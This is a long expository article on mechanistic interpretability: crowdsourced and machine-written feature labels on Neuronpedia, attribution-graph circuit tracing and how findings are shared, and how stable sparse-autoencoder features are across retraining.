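People have written only a tiny share of Neuronpedia's labels. When Lin reported the game's 10,000 labels in March 2025, Neuronpedia had more than 50 million, so the players had written about 0.02% of them. The number of human labels added since then isn't public, but even 500,000, fifty times the game's total, would be only 1% of the 2025 figure.

A handful of individual pages fit this estimate, though they are not a random sample. Feature 77511 in layer 17 of Llama Scope has one label on Neuronpedia, "phrases related to data export and file formats". GPT-4o mini wrote it, and a note beside it reads "Triggered by @bot". The feature is in no lists and has no comments. The same is true of feature 962 in layer 15 and feature 4261 in layer 17. The human labels quoted above are all on pages for GPT-2 small, the model the game used.

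An exact count would be difficult for two reasons. First, people can request machine labels. Feature 1470 in layer 16 of Gemma Scope has three machine labels on Neuronpedia, and only one has the "@bot" note. A visitor may have requested the other two, or staff may have added them in a bulk update. Neuronpedia's feed of recent labels shows which model wrote each one, but not who requested it. Second, "Uploaded by User" shows only who submitted a label, and the user may have copied it from a chatbot.

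### Credit, exports and moderation

Under Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site may publicly credit a label or a vote to the contributor's username, but the credit isn't always prominent. For example, the three user labels for neuron 2077 have only the words "Explanation Uploaded by User" beneath them. Contributors can change their usernames, but Neuronpedia can't merge accounts, so someone who starts with a throwaway account can't later move the credit to another.

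Exports of contributed labels leave out email and IP addresses, but the terms don't specify whether the exports include usernames. Attribution matters little for a casual vote, but a specialist who spends an afternoon working out one feature may want papers that use the label to cite them.

Neuronpedia's terms forbid spam, abuse of the voting system and mistreatment of other users, and Neuronpedia can ban abusive users. The terms include no process for resolving good-faith disputes between users or for removing labels that are wrong but break none of these rules.

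### Community work beyond the feature page

Much of the community's work since the game has been on tools and papers. Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, still in beta in late 2026, is a map of topics. Anyone can hover over a node and click "+ Sub-Item" to add an item. Lin and colleagues launched it in April 2026, while editors were still filling it out, and invited blog posts, datasets, notebooks, videos and replications of papers. It could help someone learn that a result has failed to replicate, which a feature page has no standard place to record.

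Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication harness is one possible source of such entries. A user tells a coding agent which paper to replicate and on which model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results in a standard format. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia plans to list the harness's replications in the Explorer and hopes to see them compared with manual ones. Until someone makes that comparison, a failed replication could mean that the agent made a mistake.

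Weightpedia, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, catalogues individual weights, rather than features, in OpenAI's small Python-code model. They set each weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples. They count a weight as understood if someone can write a regular expression (a text-matching rule) or a Python function that correctly predicts when the weight matters. This is a much stricter standard than an English label, because a program can check the rule or function on any amount of text without asking a language model what a label means. A player of the 2023 game also suggested scoring labels with regular expressions, but Lin hadn't found time to work out the details.

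Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare puts two feature pages side by side. The example in the announcement pairs a feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B with one from the instruction-tuned version, but similar pages don't establish that the features correspond.

Lin and Chanin also ask for volunteers directly. In May 2026, for example, they wanted reliable benchmarks for natural language autoencoders, but asked people not to paste the task into Claude or Codex and send back the output: "Please use the AI as a copilot, not the director." This request is slightly at odds with the replication harness they had promoted a month earlier, whose example is a one-sentence instruction to a coding agent. However, the harness is supposed to vet its results, while Neuronpedia's small staff would have to vet pasted output themselves.

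### Should people write labels or check them?

The best argument for open annotation is that some people notice things a general-purpose explainer misses. For feature 24551 of the OpenAI SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, GPT-4 Turbo's label on Neuronpedia is about "here" in "a narrative or explanatory context". A user's label specifies "so here", "but here", "well here" and "and here", and adds that the feature also fires on "I", "they", "are" or "you" immediately afterwards. Readers can test each of these claims. For a feature in layer 4, GPT-4 Turbo's label covers names of people and places, while a user narrowed it to the name of an author or speaker, as in "By LaVar Ball".

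Expertise from other fields can also help. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method for finding recurring patterns in biological networks to attribution graphs, the diagrams researchers use to share circuits. Lin and colleagues think AI agents are least likely to make this kind of contribution, "for now".

The ordinary feature page has never had many people checking it. In the game's beta period, players wrote over 3,000 labels and cast just over 500 votes, about one vote for every six labels. With tens of millions of features to label, machines have to do most of the labelling.

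Scoring labels still costs more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels. People are therefore more useful checking labels than writing them in bulk, especially for the few features that a paper or a safety test depends on.

Earlier crowdsourced studies showed raters a neuron's top examples and asked how well a description matched them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that this measures only recall, which is how much of the text that activates the neuron fits the description. A label that is too broad, like "the word 'stop'", can therefore get a perfect score. A vote on Neuronpedia has the same weakness if the voter has read only the top examples.

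On Neuronpedia, a user's label for feature 6871 from the same OpenAI SAE lists phrases like "they appear" and "it was", while GPT-4 Turbo's label is about "as" in comparisons. Someone could test both labels in a minute by typing "they seem tired" and "as tall as a house" into the feature's test box. But Neuronpedia doesn't save one-off tests, so later readers won't see the result unless the tester copies it into a comment. If Neuronpedia saved such tests beside the label they support or contradict, everyone who later opened the page could use them.

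## Sharing findings about circuits through attribution graphs

A feature's page can support a claim about that feature, such as that it fires on the word "Texas", but many of the findings researchers most want to share are about several features working together. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas seem to activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin".

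A claim like that can be false even if all its labels are right, because the Texas features might fire without affecting the answer. Some of the labels can also be poor without making the claim false. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that even imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure.

A shared finding about a circuit consists of a prompt, the features involved, any groups the analyst put them in, and a claim about which ones influenced which. Other people must be able to look up the same features and repeat the tests. A picture of labelled boxes and arrows isn't enough, because readers can't tell which features are in each box.

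### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, turned it into an open-source library, which Neuronpedia runs for its visitors. It works in four steps:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Transcoders take their place. A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.
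2. **Add the errors back.** For each token and layer, an error node holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the prediction. The program also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had when the real model read the prompt.
3. **Compute the links.** The link from feature s to feature t is a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight of all the direct routes from s to t. If s has an activation of 5 and w is 0.4, s adds 2 to the pre-activation of t. The sum of the links into a feature is its pre-activation.
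4. **Prune.** The program estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths, and removes the weakest nodes and links.

Step 2 matters because transcoders imperfectly reproduce the original model's computation. Without the error nodes, Anthropic's best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. With the error nodes and fixed attention patterns, the output matches exactly, although the replacement may still compute it differently.

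Error nodes have no inputs, so an analyst can't trace back past them. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### Replacement and completeness

Giuseppe Birardi's 2025 post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, defines two scores for how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more.

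Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78. It is higher because partly explained nodes count towards it.

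Pruning lowers the scores. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Analysts usually pin a few important features to make a smaller subgraph. Neuronpedia gives the subgraph two scores, treating every unpinned feature as an error, so pinning more features tends to raise both. Grouping the pinned features differently barely changes the scores, as Birardi found when he uploaded the same features in three groupings. The scores therefore can't show whether an analyst's groups make sense.

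### From Dallas to Austin

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes. The analyst usually starts at the output and works backwards, opening the most influential features and reading their examples. The analyst groups features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode and treats it as one concept. Neuronpedia's featured human version of the Dallas graph has 21 features in five supernodes.

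Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, summarises the hypothesis as Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. He tested it by steering:

| Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

With "capital" suppressed, the model names the state instead of its capital. With "Texas" suppressed, it still names a capital, but of the wrong state. Lin calls results like these strong evidence but not proof, which seems right. The Sacramento result is the most convincing because the hypothesis predicts that exact answer, whereas almost any other state capital would have fitted the hypothesis as well as Albany did.

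The tests also don't establish the order of the steps. All three results would fit whether "Texas" activates "capital", as Lin's arrows suggest, or the two contribute to "Austin" separately. Ameisen and colleagues faced a similar question about the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" supernode greatly weakened the answer "basketball" but had much less effect on the other supernode, so the two mostly work in parallel. The same measurement would help settle the Dallas case.

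Suppressing a whole supernode can't show that every feature in it matters. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They describe this kind of validation as very coarse.

The basic Dallas result holds for other places. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built 100 similar prompts, half about US states and half about countries. A language model grouped the features, and in 97 graphs it found a supernode for the middle step, such as "Texas". Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

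### What researchers can share

Anthropic released the library on 29 May 2025, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can trace, annotate, share and test circuits. By mid-June they had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. A finding can travel in several forms:

| Form | What the recipient gets | What can go wrong |
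|---|---|---|
| Link | The graph, with the pinned features and supernodes stored in the web address | Feature labels on the site may change later |
| Saved subgraph | The analyst's selection and groups, ready to reload | The reasons for the groups may not be recorded |
| Uploaded file | A graph made with any software, if it fits Neuronpedia's format | The file may not identify the transcoders |
| Remix | A new graph for an edited prompt or, on Gemma 2 2B, a different set of transcoders | Groups made from one set of transcoders don't fit another |
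| Download with labels | The graph and the wording of its labels | Later corrections won't reach the copy |

Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describes the public format for attribution graph files. A valid file must include the graph's name, the model, the prompt and its tokens, and the nodes and links. Each node needs a layer, a position in the prompt and a label, though the label can be blank. The software version and links to the transcoders are optional.

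The required fields don't identify which transcoders a file uses, which makes findings harder to check. Two valid files can both specify "gemma-2-2b" when one uses Google's per-layer transcoders and the other uses cross-layer transcoders. Feature 500 in layer 10 would then be a different unit in each.

Feature numbers can also look wrong, because the files for graphs that use Neuronpedia's dashboards combine the layer l and the index i into one number, (l + i)(l + i + 1)/2 + i, so feature 14110 in layer 20 appears as 99849625. Searching for that number as an ordinary index wouldn't find the feature.

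### How labels affect a finding

Analysts rely partly on labels to decide which features to open and how to group them. In June 2025, graphs began to show Lin's newer labels by default for some layers, so the label for feature 14110 in layer 20 changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8". Even with the same model and links, an analyst studying a prompt whose answer is 8 could easily have ignored the feature under the old label, but would probably have placed it next to the output under the new one.

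The Dallas graph has a similar case. The automatic label for feature 12928 in layer 1 is "AssemblyCulture", but Birardi's method labels it "(texas) related". The feature's top example is a Texas government document that mentions Texas and Austin, so the second label is more plausible. One document is weak evidence, though, and the feature may respond to something else in official texts.

A wrong label can change the explanation of a circuit. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had mistaken an intermediate step for a result. They caught the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition problem, but testing every case isn't possible for a subject like refusals.

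A supernode's name can also suggest a meaning for a feature that the feature's own page doesn't support. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". This is reasonable because only the feature's response to "Michael Jordan" matters on that prompt, but anyone who copied the supernode's name onto the feature's page would mislabel the feature.

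### What sharing has produced

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint study, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, on Neuronpedia. Four teams split the training and comparison of eleven transcoder architectures. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a direct linear connection to a per-layer transcoder improved its predictions of MLP outputs but didn't clearly improve the graphs, so researchers can't reliably choose a design for circuit tracing by prediction error alone.

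The study also reports that several groups had reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own software, so the results are less likely to have come from a bug in one library. But the groups were collaborating and using the same basic method, so they could all miss the same things. Addition may be one example. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs show what look like lookup tables. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds any two numbers.

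**Probe prompting** automates the grouping of features into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". They record where each feature fires most strongly on these prompts. Fixed rules then give the feature a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and a later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

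Over five prompts, the subgraphs in Birardi's post had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness score of 0.83. The full graphs scored 0.70 and 0.90. Since these scores mostly reflect how many important features a subgraph includes, the later steering tests are better evidence that the groups are useful. In 49 tests, Birardi and Paulo tried to change another state's capital to Austin by suppressing that state's features and amplifying features from the Dallas graph:

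| Features amplified | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Probe prompting's supernodes | 40 of 49 |
| The human analyst's supernodes | 38 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |
| The most influential features, ignoring groups | At most 6 of 49 |

Probe prompting put 458 features of the Dallas graph into supernodes, about 22 times as many as the human analyst did. Its replacement score was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the human version, but it succeeded in only two more swaps, so the much higher score made little difference to how well the supernodes steered the model. The method also worked less well on some other subjects, succeeding in 72.8% of all swaps between US states but only 18.9% of swaps between painters.

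**Network-motif analysis** looks for small patterns of links that occur more often than they would by chance. *Applying Network Motif Analysis to Transformer Attribution*, Michael Kenney's post on his tool, covers 99 graphs from Neuronpedia. All of them had unusually many feedforward loops, in which A influences C both directly and through B. In the Dallas graph, for example, the token "state" feeds a feature in layer 1 and a feature in layer 2, and the layer 1 feature also feeds the layer 2 feature.

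Kenney compared each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions that kept the number of links at each node, so the loops aren't just a result of having many links. But a pattern found in every graph can't explain what is special about any one of them. The strength of the pattern varied between types of task, though Kenney warns that the categories were coarse and some had few graphs. Counting loops requires no labels, so relabelling the features can't change the counts.

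**Graphs with attention features** address a serious gap in ordinary graphs, which take the attention patterns as given and so can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about "Aunt Sally" with "Sally", an ordinary graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text. It doesn't show how the model found the name, which was probably by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt" before.

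In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added OpenMOSS's solution to Neuronpedia for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graphs include sparse attention features, drawn as triangles, and list the pairs of features that made the model attend from one position to another. One example is a new version of the Dallas graph. Redrawing an old circuit this way may reveal steps that the original graph couldn't show.

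### Do two analysts group the same graph alike?

None of the studies above compared how two people independently grouped the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of their groups and left readers to judge them. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the kinds of group they needed, because the right groups depend on the claim being made. In their acronym example, three features for different uses of "digital" belong together because only the initial D matters. On a prompt about spelling or capital letters, an analyst might need to separate them.

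Some rules would exclude bad groups. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features automatically by comparing what activates them and how they affect the output. It is designed to avoid combining features with opposite effects, since those effects would partly cancel out if the features were steered together. But many groupings could satisfy that rule.

Patel and colleagues came closest to comparing automatic grouping with the work of human analysts. They took 15 graphs that people had annotated and had GPT-5 mini group the features into supernodes, using the features' descriptions, the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. To score a supernode, a language model read a description of it and tried to pick out its one member from ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups, 80.8% for the automatic groups when the software used only the 50 most influential features, and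 22.1% for random groups.

This shows that the automatic groups are easy to describe, but not that they match the human ones. The test also favours the software, which built its groups mainly from the same kind of descriptions the scorer used. Human analysts can also group features by their links and positions, and a good group of that kind may be hard to recognise from descriptions. On arithmetic prompts, where such details matter, the software's labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

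Measuring agreement between people would be simple. Suppose one analyst groups five features as {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and another groups them as {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Of the ten pairs of features, both analysts put two together and keep four apart, so they agree on six, a raw agreement of 60%. A full study would also correct for agreement by chance and count the features that only one analyst included.

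Annotating a graph takes one or two hours, so a second analyst could redo all 15 in 15 to 30 hours. The study should then repeat the steering tests with both sets of groups. The Dallas swaps suggest that very different groups can lead to similar results, so some disagreement may do little harm. But if two analysts' groups led to different conclusions about the circuit, a link to one person's graph would not adequately support the finding.

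## Whether a feature survives retraining of the autoencoder

Labels and supernodes refer to numbered features in one trained SAE. Researchers retrain SAEs to use more data, a wider dictionary or a better training rule. The language model stays the same, but the new dictionary usually has its features in a different order, and some of the old ones may be missing. To reuse a label, researchers need a rule for deciding when features from two dictionaries are the same.

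### Direction, firing and effect

Most studies compare decoder vectors. Two features match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7. There are two common ways to choose the pairs:

- **Many-to-one matching** finds, for each feature in one dictionary, the most similar feature in the other. Several features can have the same partner.
- **One-to-one matching** gives every feature a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

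For dictionaries of the same size, the choice makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got almost the same set of matched features.

A decoder vector shows what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but not when it does so. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, also compare firing patterns. If f and g are the activations of two features on the same token, then:

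firing similarity = average of (f × g) / √(average of f² × average of g²)

Firing similarity is 1 if the features always fire together in the same proportion, and 0 if they never fire on the same token. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and firing similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two features could have the same decoder vector while one fires only in English text and the other only in French. Conversely, if two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, a feature for one will fire exactly when a feature for the other does.

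Researchers can also compare two features' causal effects by removing each feature's contribution and measuring how the model's output changes. If the rest of the model were linear, causal similarity would equal firing similarity times the cosine between their effects on the output. Features that never fire together would score zero, even if they pushed the output in the same direction.

How much this matters depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that decoder and firing similarity agreed closely in GPT-2 small once the decoder cosine was above 0.5. But *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that some SAE features matched known directions at a strict threshold of 0.90 yet never fired when the thing they supposedly represent was present. These were 9% of the matches in a well-trained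 SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have similar causal effects in two image models. Li trained SAEs from different seeds, matched their features one-to-one, then removed a feature and, separately, its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, or when Li shuffled the matches. The percentages may differ for language models, but someone who wants to reuse a label for steering needs this kind of test.

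### When only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small EleutherAI model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

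They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some features must therefore be much less likely to reappear than others.

Features without a match can still have good labels. Paulo and Belrose give these examples, with each label's detection score in brackets:

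| Cosine | Label in one SAE | Label of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | Percent symbols (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

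They chose low-cosine pairs with a large gap in scores, so the table doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that a catalogue could lose a well-supported label about Supreme Court citations only because someone retrained the SAE from another seed.

### Wider dictionaries and more data

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they compared the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. One of these unmatched features fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose about twice as much as the larger SAE's, so the smaller SAE was missing information, not just dividing it up differently.

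The other 879 features had a close match. Since the smaller dictionary has only 768 features, at least 111 must have shared a match with another feature, and one-to-one matching would have left at least that many unmatched. Many-to-one matching is therefore better when a catalogue moves to a wider dictionary.

Leask and colleagues chose their threshold by adding features from the larger SAE to the smaller one. Features with a low cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, while those with a high similarity duplicated existing features and made it worse. The best threshold was about 0.7 for GPT-2, but they used 0.4 for Gemma Scope. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 is still far above chance. Because the share of features counted as surviving depends on the threshold,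 it means little unless the threshold is reported too.

More training data also changes the features, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the 5-million-token version reconstructed almost as well as the 500-million-token version, but the two shared only 2% of features under Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 50 million tokens, the overlap rose to 29%.

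Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently, so they probably began from the same random weights. Copying a catalogue's labels from one dictionary to the other by index would still mislabel feature 2782, whose label is about the word "average" in the 5-million-token SAE and about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code in the full one.

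### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. The SAEs differed only in their seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This share estimates the feature's stability, the probability that a similar feature reappears with another seed.

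The average was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match. They also used a different model, took activations from the residual stream instead of an MLP, and used dictionaries half the size.

Features varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Relatively few were near the middle. These shares are approximate, because elsewhere the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.

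Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features matter by setting groups of features to zero and measuring the damage. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the team zeroed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, zeroing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's next-token predictions, while zeroing the stable ones did much more harm. This is good evidence that unstable features matter less on average, but weaker evidence about how much a particular unstable feature matters on the rare text where it fires.

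Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the machine-written labels of stable and unstable features, using only labels with detection scores above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. A typical label for an unstable feature describes words that start with "Tor", and a typical label for a stable one describes the phrase "so as to". GPT-5 identified a label's group correctly 88% of the time.

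A label's wording is still a poor guide to whether a single feature is stable, because stable features are much more common. The comparison covered 6,547 stable features and 1,020 unstable ones. About 740 of the stable features had labels containing "substring", compared with about 400 of the unstable ones, so a label with that word was more likely to belong to a stable feature.

A high label score doesn't reliably show that a feature is stable. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score, but roughly 64% of unstable features also had labels that scored above 0.7. Stability also provides information that label scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2, whose features can also get plausible labels, they found almost no stable features.

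The unstable share varies widely between models. It was 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in one of the Pythia-160M dictionaries. In the main GPT-2 setup, the share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### The same space without the same features

When a feature fails to reappear, the information it represented may still be in the new dictionary. Suppose one SAE has these four decoder vectors:

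- a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- a₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- a₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another has these:

- b₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
- b₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- b₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- b₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

All eight vectors have length one, and within each set they are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any a and any b is either 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space. For example, a₁ is half the sum of b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄, and a₂ is half of b₁ + b₂ − b₃ − b₄. (SAE features can't have negative activations, so a real SAE would need extra features pointing the opposite way to use the second set fully.)

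If the catalogue has a label for a₁, no single feature in the second dictionary should receive it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would not help, because a₁ would then match all four features.

The penalty on active features doesn't always determine which set an SAE learns. The activation (2, 0, 0, 0) needs one feature from the first set or four from the second, while (1, 1, 1, 1) needs four from the first or one from the second. If both kinds of activation are equally common, the penalty favors neither set, and the result can depend on the random seed.

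Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and the main directions of that smaller space were similar from seed to seed. They also built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

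*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies another cause of instability. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which dominate the direction in which activations vary most. SAEs trained from different seeds reconstruct this direction with different features, and these features can rank among the most important. Some unstable features could therefore be among the first a researcher looks at, even though unstable features may have little effect on average.

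### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also split into several, leaving its label with no single clear match. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64.

Suvorikova and colleagues calculate the firing similarity between a feature and its pieces in an ideal split, where the pieces have the same decoder vector as the original but never fire on the same token as each other. The similarity is the square root of the piece's share of the original's squared activation. For three equal pieces, that is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Matching by decoder vector would give all three pieces the label "base64 text", which would be too broad for each of them, while matching by firing pattern with a threshold of 0.7 would not give the label to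 any of them.

Features can also combine. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has separate features for colours and shapes, while a larger one has a feature for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary incurs a lower sparsity penalty because it needs only one active feature per object. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the combined feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each. It would just pass the usual threshold for both labels, although neither describes it properly.

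To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the features.

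Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose more specific features take over "lion" and other words that made up 10% of the squared activation of a feature for words starting with L. The feature's firing similarity with the original is still √0.9, or about 0.95, so the match looks almost perfect even though the feature no longer fires on "lion", as its label implies it should.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption causes most of the differences between seeds. Longer training tends to increase absorption, but it made their SAEs more alike.

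### Training methods that promise more stable features

The simplest remedy is to use a different sparsity rule. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with a ReLU and the original penalty, compared with 10% for TopK at about the same sparsity. But the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU, the rule that Gemma Scope 2 mostly uses, was a good compromise, with 3% unstable features and 88% of the variance explained.

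Weight regularisation penalises large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live features that matched across seeds by Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the features died. In one comparison, the regularised SAE had 1,699 live features, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary one. The number of shared features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

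Steering also seemed to improve, with success rates rising from 6.3% to 13.0%. But Jedryszek and Crook steered only with features that had valid labels, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the regularised SAE had none. If we count those as failures, the success rate falls to 8%. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the regularised SAE with an ordinary one of the same size.

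Aligned training forces the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. This stops an SAE from learning a feature that reads one direction and writes an unrelated one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that the method nearly eliminated dead features, improved reconstruction and made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. They tested stability on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and reported it as an average cosine, which doesn't show how many more labels would have a match.

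In an ordinary SAE, features for which the same dot product was close to 1 were more likely to have a close match in another dictionary, with a correlation of 0.65. Computing it requires only the weights, so maintainers of existing catalogues could use it to flag features that probably won't survive retraining.

Pooling combines features from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. A modest number of runs was enough to remove most unstable features, though some of the chosen features became less stable during the further training. Pooling is the most promising remedy for a catalogue because it selects features that recur across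 runs, but it multiplies the compute needed for training.

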